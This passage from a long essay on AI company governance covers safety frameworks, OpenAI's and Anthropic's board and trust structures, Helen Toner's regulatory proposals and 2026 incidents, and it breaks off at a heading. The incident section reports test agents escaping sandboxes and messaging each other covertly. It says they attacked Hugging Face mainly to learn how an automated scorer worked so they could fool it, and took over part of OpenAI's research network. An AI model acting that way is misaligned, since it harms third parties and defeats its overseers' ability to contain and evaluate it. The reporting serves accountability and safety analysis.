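Anthropic's policy had its first real test in May 2025, as the company prepared to release Claude Opus 4. In one trial, Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The company had not established that the model crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, but could not rule it out, so it applied them as a precaution. OpenAI made a similar choice that July for ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer. Both companies accepted extra trouble and expense in an ambiguous case, as their frameworks were designed to make them do.

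Yet eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic amended the security standard that the release would trigger. The new version no longer required the company to protect the model against theft by sophisticated insiders. The change may have reflected a reasonable view of what any company could manage, but Anthropic made it just before the old wording would have become binding.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion, such as mass political manipulation, as a danger. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions for doing so included a public statement that it had relaxed them. Anthropic went further the next year. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, an unsigned news digest, described Anthropic's new policy as a choice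 to race competitors rather than delay risky AI.

These escape clauses have some logic, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But they also make each company's promise only as strong as the conduct of its least careful competitor, and no chief executive can solve that problem by being sincere.

OpenAI's best-known broken promise was about computing power. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over four years. The pledge looked like an excellent costly signal, because the company needed the same chips for its products and had promised a specific share.

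Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing about half a dozen people, that the team's allotment had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. The pledge did not say how OpenAI would measure the share or when the team would receive it, so the company could have replied that it still had three years left. Disbanding the team made that reply much less convincing. OpenAI suffered some bad publicity and lost some respected researchers, but no outsider had the power to inspect its accounts or make it provide the computing power.

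Some promises weakened even though no one revoked them. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an unsigned wiki, quotes a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers a few days for evaluations that had previously taken weeks or months. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient, partly automated testing. That explanation could be true, and a quick test can be a good one, but again only OpenAI was able to show that it was true. In 2023, Google joined other companies in pledging to report publicly on the capabilities and limits of significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish its first safety document for the model.

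### The exchange in The Economist

On 26 May 2024, nine days after Leike's public complaint, two former outside directors of OpenAI argued for laws to govern AI firms. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote that they had joined the board thinking its structure might become a blueprint for others, but now believed that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

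They wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and kept a nonprofit in charge after it needed investors. Because self-governance had failed even there, they argued, governments should start building effective regulation at once.

Toner and McCauley claimed only that self-governance is unreliable, and one failure is enough to show that, though not that self-governance always fails. Someone could also deny that OpenAI was the most favourable case, because it had left its board with so little information and so few allies, or blame the failure on the directors' own mistakes. Anthropic's founders presumably thought they could design something better. But to find out, the public would have to wait for another company's experiment, and Toner and McCauley thought the stakes were too high for that.

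According to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024), the former board members also stood by Altman's dismissal in their article, citing senior leaders who had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying". They added that his return to the board and the departure of safety-focused staff were bad signs for OpenAI.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back, replied four days later. They wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of nearly daily contact (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). They relied on the outside review of the firing for the rest of their defense. They also agreed that AI needs effective regulation and mentioned OpenAI's talks with government officials. That same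 week, OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee led by its directors.

Their observation of Altman is evidence of his conduct in those six months, but only weak evidence of his conduct in the years before, because a chief executive whose board has just fired him for a lack of candour has a strong reason to be candid with the next board. The reported reply did not address profit incentives, which would put pressure on an honest chief executive too, except to agree that regulation was necessary.

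That agreement turned out to be limited, because both sides could endorse "effective regulation" while disagreeing about nearly every actual bill. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety, and argued that the federal government should set such rules. No such federal law existed, though one can reasonably prefer a single national law to fifty state ones.

Toner and McCauley also worried that clumsy rules could burden small companies and hinder competition, and that leading companies might obtain "regulatory 'moats'" to keep newcomers out. They believed policymakers had to write the rules independently of those companies. Business Insider noted that the Department of Homeland Security had just set up a 22-member AI safety board that included Altman and the chief executives of Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

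### What Toner asked Congress to do

Toner turned the general demand into specific proposals on 17 September 2024, when she testified to a Senate subcommittee. She said her time at OpenAI had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Even companies trying hard to do the right thing, she said, had to attract investors and scarce staff and beat their rivals to market. Some set a launch date and fitted in what safety work they could before it, when they should have waited to launch until they met a safety standard. She asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way.

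Toner still held to this view in August 2026, when OpenAI announced a pause over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her view that companies should take as long as they need to reach a sensible standard of safety, whether voluntarily or under compulsion, and that "pacing the frontier" does not mean a fixed delay.

Her first proposal to the Senate was to require developers of high-stakes AI systems to report on their training data, their tests of capabilities and safety, their risk management, and real-world accidents. They would also have to report on models they used only inside the company. Toner thought this would narrow the gap between what companies know and what the government knows, so that lawmakers could notice and respond to changes. According to Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"*, in 2025 she suggested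 that Congress could start more simply, by inviting executives to hearings and asking how they test their models and what results they get. She noted that what the companies' policy teams say in Washington often differs from what their engineers think.

Disclosure alone leaves the public relying on a company's description of itself, so Toner also wanted outside audits. Congress could require them for some AI systems and create a federal authority to license the auditors. A company could show confidential material to a vetted auditor without publishing it, which she called a middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency. In a TED talk earlier that year, quoted in OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies*, she said auditors were needed so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework".

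Toner told the senators that nobody had an agreed, scientifically grounded method for assessing a model's risks. An auditor could therefore check whether a company had run the tests it described and reported the scores honestly, but could not certify that the model was safe. Toner wanted the government to fund research into measuring AI systems, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other agencies, so that such certification would eventually be possible.

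She also asked for stronger protection for whistleblowers. American law generally protects employees who report illegal acts, but an AI company can do something dangerous without breaking any law, for instance by skipping a test that it had only promised to run. Toner wanted employees to have clear legal channels for reporting such concerns. In May 2024 the news site Vox had revealed that OpenAI made departing staff sign an agreement never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

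These measures would help little if officials could not understand the information they received, so Toner proposed faster federal hiring of technical staff and more money for the agencies that employ them. She also asked Congress to clarify who is liable when AI causes harm, which would give developers a financial reason to take care. In 2025 she told 80,000 Hours that policymakers often turn to companies because the companies can explain what is technically realistic, and that independent researchers could offer the same knowledge without the commercial interest.

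The companies usually answered that the science was too young for regulation. Toner replied that they were building more capable systems and releasing them to hundreds of millions of people anyway. She proposed starting with light measures and preparing stronger ones that Congress could enact quickly if the technology required it. This leaves open who would decide that stronger measures were needed, and on what evidence, but it is consistent with her stated uncertainty about how much time there was and how hard advanced AI would be to control.

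Toner was also wary of giving the government too much control. In 2023, many people worried about catastrophic AI risks wanted developers to obtain a licence before training a frontier model. *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025) describes two workshops she helped organise that August on how licensing could work, after which she concluded that it was not feasible, at least at that time. She also criticised a common assumption in AI safety circles that fewer leading projects, perhaps only one, would be better. A single project would be easier to regulate and have no rivals to race, but if it succeeded, a very small group would control an extremely powerful technology. Toner told 80,000 Hours that such arrangements have historically been "really bad".

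Toner admitted that she had no complete answer. She feared both concentrated power and a catastrophe from badly controlled AI, and many remedies for one make the other worse. Disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection appealed to her partly because they avoid this tradeoff. They help more people notice mistakes without putting one new person in charge of preventing them.

Toner saw some progress by September 2025. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 but then commissioned an expert report. The legislature used the report to write a milder bill, SB 53, which the governor signed at the end of that month. Toner called the bill "an astonishing triumph of sensible policymaking over distorted rhetoric", but acknowledged that it was a smaller step than SB 1047, "in both good and bad ways".

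### Adaptation buffers

Rules for frontier companies cannot contain a dangerous capability for long, because other people eventually learn to reproduce it. Some experts have concluded that governments must stop such capabilities from spreading, as they have tried to do with nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argued for this in 2025, proposed tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of dangerous models and building in technical safeguards to keep such models away from terrorists.

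Toner accepted that AI might soon help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argued that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets rapidly cheaper. A task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Restrictions on very large clusters may therefore work against someone trying to build the most advanced model, but they will not keep a particular dangerous skill from spreading.

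Toner asked readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expected AI controls of this kind to become steadily more invasive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also draws a comparison with nuclear weapons. It argues that nuclear controls have taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that governments could enforce them only because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

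Her alternative was to use what she called the adaptation buffer, the period between when people can specifically forecast that a dangerous capability will become widely available and when it does. Governments and companies can spend that time making society more resilient. For example, they might help power grid operators improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. Toner said these were only illustrations, as she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

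She also wanted to make the buffer longer. Companies could keep new frontier models private for a while before equivalents became openly available, and they could get earlier warning by running more trials of how much a model helps people make weapons. Her disagreement with advocates of non-proliferation was narrower than her title suggests, because she objected to trying to withhold a capability indefinitely but supported delaying it for a year or two.

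On 80,000 Hours, Wiblin pressed Toner on the weakest part of her case for adaptation. Defences against engineered pandemics might prove too difficult or expensive, he said, which would leave non-proliferation as the only option. Toner answered that the models would spread anyway. She also thought that some people exaggerate how inevitable a disaster would be, since police work, controls on materials and chatbots' refusals all hinder attackers. Her answer is a good argument against relying on permanent restrictions, but it does not show that adaptation will succeed, and she did not say it would. If several threats arrived within a few years, she wrote, "I don't particularly like our chances". She also did not offer adaptation as a solution to AI systems that escape human control, a problem people have no experience with.

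Anthropic later did something very like what she had described. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card on 7 April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding ways into computer systems that the company would not release it to the public. It gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences before less responsible developers caught up. Anthropic chose when to reveal the danger and which defenders to admit. If Anthropic had kept the result to itself, part of the buffer would have passed before anyone else knew it had begun.

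## Who can overrule the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's leaders chose to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. Whether anyone could have stopped them from releasing it depends mainly on who picks the company's directors and what information those directors can get. Both companies have rewritten these rules since Toner left OpenAI's board. OpenAI did so in October 2025, and Anthropic did so when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

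### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI first planned to free its business entirely from the nonprofit's oversight. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review of the plan in October 2024, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company to change it. Jennings was acting for the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI completed a revised restructuring a year later, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose it in court.

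The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the business. Its control comes instead from a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company, now a public benefit corporation. Under a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell itself. The memorandum describes the nonprofit's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them, so investors might also be able to vote a director out, though the nonprofit would still choose the replacement.

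On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation would normally also weigh investors' financial interests. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, counted this rule as one of two "silver linings", along with the authority of the Safety and Security Committee.

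That committee belongs to the nonprofit, and the company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds for release. This power is stronger than any in the safety frameworks.

Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee and is not allowed to be a director of the company. When the restructuring took effect, every other member of the nonprofit board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least one more nonprofit director who is not on the company's board, and they allowed all the rest to serve on both.

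The overlap helps because people who sit on both boards should know far more about the business than the outside directors did in 2023. But if the nonprofit board ever needed to overrule the company's board, most of its members would be overruling themselves. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the yearly training that these directors must take on their separate duties.

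Bonta's office must get at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or to losing its right to appoint directors. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine the proposal, and senior people from the company must be available to meet his staff every quarter. Bonta has no veto and would have to persuade a judge to intervene. The terms could also change by agreement. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify any terms that got in the way of a stock market listing.

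Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors who dismissed Altman did try to use their authority, which complicates his claim a little, but their defeat is a good reason to ask for more than a list of formal powers.

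### Paul Christiano joins the safety committee

Christiano announced on 9 September 2026 that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. The nonprofit had seven weeks left to meet a requirement that at least two of its directors not sit on the company's board. If Christiano stays off the company's board, he and Kolter satisfy that requirement.

Christiano wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and said the figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He thought reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. Meanwhile, he wrote, a developer could do a good deal alone by slowing down when necessary, publishing evidence about how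 well its safeguards work, and helping to write shared standards.

By November he was more worried. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms, because their security was too weak to keep anyone from stealing the results. He expected fixing the security to take months, possibly as long as a year. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

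It is unclear whether the committee could order such a stop, even if every member agreed with him. The memorandum lets it oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment" and require "mitigation measures", but the only drastic measure it names is halting the release of a model or system. Research on algorithms can continue for months without a release. The committee could argue that a research pause is a mitigation measure, but the company could dispute that.

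Christiano's standard, that outsiders should judge developers by what they can verify, is also hard to apply to his own committee. Outsiders could not distinguish a committee that never objects from one that settles its objections privately before each launch.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than a parent nonprofit. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trust elects and can remove a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

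In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement described the trustees as experts in AI and ethics. The membership has since changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed four trustees and one empty seat in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

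Seven of Anthropic's founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not pick. The share carries no right to profits, and issuing more stock cannot dilute its vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic stock, but they would keep the vote after doing so. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9 percent, and Anthropic warned them in the filing that they would generally be unable to affect any outcome.

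Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot use this share alone. Unless most of the seven founders agree, its votes are split in the same way as the public shareholders' votes. He and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, would need two more founders to agree with them. The others are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, Popular AI (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still describes as a co-founder, has no part in it, Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. The seven left OpenAI to start a company together, so they may not disagree often, but the decision is still shared among them. The special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

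The trust's power has no expiry date, but other people can change it. Fortune reported that before the public offering, a large enough supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. One of the thresholds for altering the trust was 85 percent of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an older version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong contributor loops (2026) read the certificate as amended in September 2026 and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. The contributor inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

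For its IPO, Anthropic planned a special class of stock for employees that would carry no economic rights but serve as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). The founders cannot hold these shares. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. On that reading, the trustees are independent of the founders only as long as employees do not side with the founders.

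### If the chief executive wants to release a model that safety staff oppose

Suppose testers at each company believe a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon, but the chief executive thinks their test exaggerates the danger.

At OpenAI, the chief executive first decides whether to release a model, but the Safety and Security Committee can then stop the release, even if the model is within the thresholds. Altman could not appeal to the company's directors on financial grounds, because they are allowed to consider only the mission.

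The committee is better informed than Toner and her colleagues were. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever its directors receive about safety. This right would not help him if executives kept a bad result from the directors, but another provision might. The nonprofit can ask for access to the company's models, research and employees when it reasonably needs them for its mission, and if the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit board's view prevails. In principle, the committee could have its own experts repeat the disputed test. The 2023 board had no comparable right, and if this one is used, it may be the most useful improvement in the restructuring.

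The nonprofit board could overrule the committee by changing its authority, after giving Bonta notice of any material change. It could get the same result by replacing the committee's members, for which the memorandum does not require notice. Staff and investors seem less likely to revolt over a delayed launch than over a dismissed chief executive, because a delay harms them less and some of the staff would have asked for it. If the committee blocked the company's main product for a year, they might well react as they did in 2023.

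Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide first on a release. Kaplan, who held the latter post in 2025, is one of the seven founders who now share the controlling vote. The trustees cannot block the release themselves and act mainly through the directors they choose. According to Popular AI, the filing states that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article published four days before the filing, described the trust as able to block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed.

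Those directors could overrule Amodei if they had the votes, but in early October 2026 they did not. The trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, and one of those four had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust's remaining choices, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, sat with the two Amodeis and an investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi. If the three had voted together against the other three, the rules then in force would have let the chief executive break the tie, as loops pointed out. The trustees could have given their directors a majority by filling the empty seat.

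The trustees could also remove a director who had sided with Amodei, but probably not before the launch. The company has to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Otherwise, the trustees depend on directors and executives for information, and the directors depend on the executives. Investors would have no vote on the release. The employees' special shares would matter only if the dispute led to an attempt to change the trust.

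### If directors want to dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI's company board can dismiss Altman. If it refused, the nonprofit board could replace its members with people who would, though it would seldom need to because the two boards share so many members. The directors would not have to warn the attorneys general, whose notice requirements cover changes to the company's control and governance but do not mention the choice of chief executive.

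OpenAI's directors would have better information than the board had in 2023 and more experience of running large organisations. The rule that they consider only the mission might not help them, because it applies to safety and security, and the old board said it fired Altman because it had lost trust in him. A company director who feared for the share price could say that a dispute about candour was an ordinary business matter. The nonprofit's directors must always put the mission first, but they now also look after a stake worth a quarter of the company, and a botched dismissal would reduce its value.

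The restructuring doesn't stop staff and investors from reversing the decision as they did before. Employees still own shares whose value depends on the company's success, and they can still leave. Investors no longer have a cap on their returns, so they have more to lose. The attorneys general could go to court if the settlement broke the terms of the memorandum, but reinstating Altman under pressure, as the last board did, might not break any of them.

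According to Anthropic's account of the trust, the company's board also selects and oversees the chief executive. With all four of their seats filled, the trust's directors could dismiss Amodei even if everyone else on the board objected. With one seat empty, they might need another vote, but Amodei could not break a tie about his own job because the tie-breaking rule excludes decisions in which the chief executive has a conflict of interest. The founders could not use their 50.1 percent to remove the directors who had voted against him, because only the trust can do that.

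Anthropic's founders could try to change the trust, but they would apparently need the employees' support. The 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff had no legal force, whereas Anthropic's employees could vote as well as threaten to leave. Giving employees this power is defensible, because four or five outsiders could misjudge a good chief executive whom the staff would know much better. But the staff would also own stock, and they might have heard no more of the directors' evidence than OpenAI's employees had. A chief executive with the support of the other founders and most employees could probably survive the trust's opposition.

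If founders with four of the seven votes turned against Amodei, they could decide how to vote the special share, and so whether he kept a seat on the board. He would still have his own stock, and he also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, but neither would come close to a majority.

Anthropic's investors have little formal power over such a dispute. Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares, and Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12 percent. Their influence comes from the computing they sell. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, by Mowshowitz's count, and had $131 billion on hand before the offering. Google can tie part of its financing to Anthropic's revenue, Rijo reported, so a dismissal that drove away customers could also cost Anthropic some of that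 financing.

But no single supplier has as much power over Anthropic as Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google and Broadcom both provide computing equipment and financing, and both bought shares in the offering. Anthropic estimated that it would keep about $117 billion of the money it raised. With that much cash, its board could wait a few weeks for people to calm down, whereas OpenAI's directors had five days.

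### Founder control elsewhere

Shares that give founders extra votes have become common. Lichtenberg cited figures showing that 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Mark Zuckerberg has such shares at Meta, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted, and the founders of Google and SpaceX have similar ones.

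| Company | Who controls most shareholder votes | What happens if directors want a new chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who is also chief executive | Zuckerberg can replace the directors |
| Google, through its parent company Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Page and Brin can back the directors or replace them. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, cannot |
| SpaceX, which has an AI division | Elon Musk, who is also chief executive | Musk can replace the directors |

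Toner's phrase "any one person" applies almost literally to Meta and SpaceX. At each company, the directors can advise the chief executive and may sometimes persuade him, but if they voted him out, he could elect a board that would reinstate him, even without a letter of support from the staff.

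## What the incidents and disputes of 2026 showed about company assurances

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice several safety problems that their boards would have wanted to know about. The problems came from agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. During tests, some agents broke into other organisations' computers, and the companies then had to decide how much to disclose.

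### The intrusion at Hugging Face

To keep its tests safe, OpenAI relied on running agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, many without internet access. This containment mattered most in its cybersecurity tests, because OpenAI ran them without the full set of safeguards on its public products to see the most its models could do. In its first statement about the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) still described the test environment as "highly isolated".

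Agents had in fact been reaching the internet since May. In July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, that no person had told them to carry out. They obtained a limited amount of private data from the platform. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI.

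Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An alarm went off inside OpenAI on 19 July. Its staff traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents on 20 July, and the company said so publicly on 21 July.

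The public waited about a day after OpenAI knew, but what happened earlier is more troubling. OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team had seen agents leaving one another messages and using the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages or realise what they meant. They fixed the problems they could see, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. OpenAI published this account on 26 August, three months after the first sighting.

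This did not require anyone to lie. An executive who told the board in June that the sandboxes were working could have believed it.

By 24 July, executives at other AI companies were also demanding a fuller account from OpenAI, which that day promised a technical report but gave no date. Greg Brockman, its president, had avoided journalists' questions the day before, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing to build defences, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. OpenAI's eventual technical report ran to 37 pages but left out the instructions that its researchers had given the agents. The company did not respond when Forlini asked about them.

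### What outsiders could check

OpenAI also let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend six days at the company. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and its written reasoning. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them fuller data after they raised questions and pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

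OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. After the visit, the investigators concluded that the agents broke in mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for safety because an agent that tries to deceive its examiners is harder to supervise than one that looks up answers.

But OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May. The investigation also did not cover the company's own inquiry, its planned repairs, or a later episode in which agents took control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the basic terms of the visit, although METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note saying so. Outsiders therefore have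 a fairly good account of what the agents did during one week in July, but they have to rely on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew in May and June.

The investigators knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting anyone in, and they wrote that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, and one of them, Ajeya Cotra, has since written that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", a remark that MacCarthy and Beier (2026) quote in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*. Still, an investigator who hopes for another invitation is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to enter.

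According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a proper inquiry would need, among other things, the ability to search training records for similar incidents. METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see which parts caused the behavior.

Outside researchers made some discoveries without a company's invitation. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. It had found them reading public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, with no sign that they had reached anything private. The same day Transluce, a research lab, announced that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI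 says its models engaged with US government websites* that Transluce had found traces of the agents' activity on the open web and told OpenAI about them.

Transluce could not be certain who was behind some of the other activity it found, and only the companies can match such traces to their own logs. MacCarthy and Beier cite a news report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong. Many may be trivial, but for now the companies themselves determine which ones are.

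### OpenAI's pause in training

On 7 August OpenAI separately announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Without human help, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. Staff had reached this conclusion only the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model even during development, so the company paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model's development because of cyber concerns.

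Eleven days later OpenAI added that, after the Hugging Face incident, it had stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also described new monitoring that increased the computing needed for the monitored work by roughly a fifth. Mia Glaese, who leads safety at the company, told an interviewer that it was "very far from everything running back to normal" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*).

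In the terms of Toner's 2023 paper on costly signals, the lost training time was a sunk cost and the monitoring is an installment cost. A company that did not care about safety would prefer to avoid both. But outsiders heard about the two-week pause apparently only after it had ended, and nobody independent measured what it cost. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had just attacked another company and taken over some of OpenAI's own computers, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and lost customers. A chief executive who thought only about profit might have paused too. The pause may have made the public safer, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's leaders than it first seems.

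OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, ten days after telling the public it was on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests modelled on the July incident, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after forbidden targets 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did.

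If the tests were sound, that is a large improvement. But OpenAI designed and ran them itself, and it was rewriting its safety framework in the same weeks. Toner's advice that August was to take as long as necessary to reach a sensible standard of safety. OpenAI may have done that, but it also decided what test results were good enough.

Better evidence of restraint came around the start of October, when OpenAI shelved the launch of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI let the reason become public, though it could have lowered the pass mark or redefined the test and gone ahead with the launch, and few outsiders would have been able to object.

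None of these delays was long enough for OpenAI to lose its place among the leaders, and MacCarthy and Beier think the fear of that loss keeps companies racing. The events of August are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave if safety required a year's delay.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

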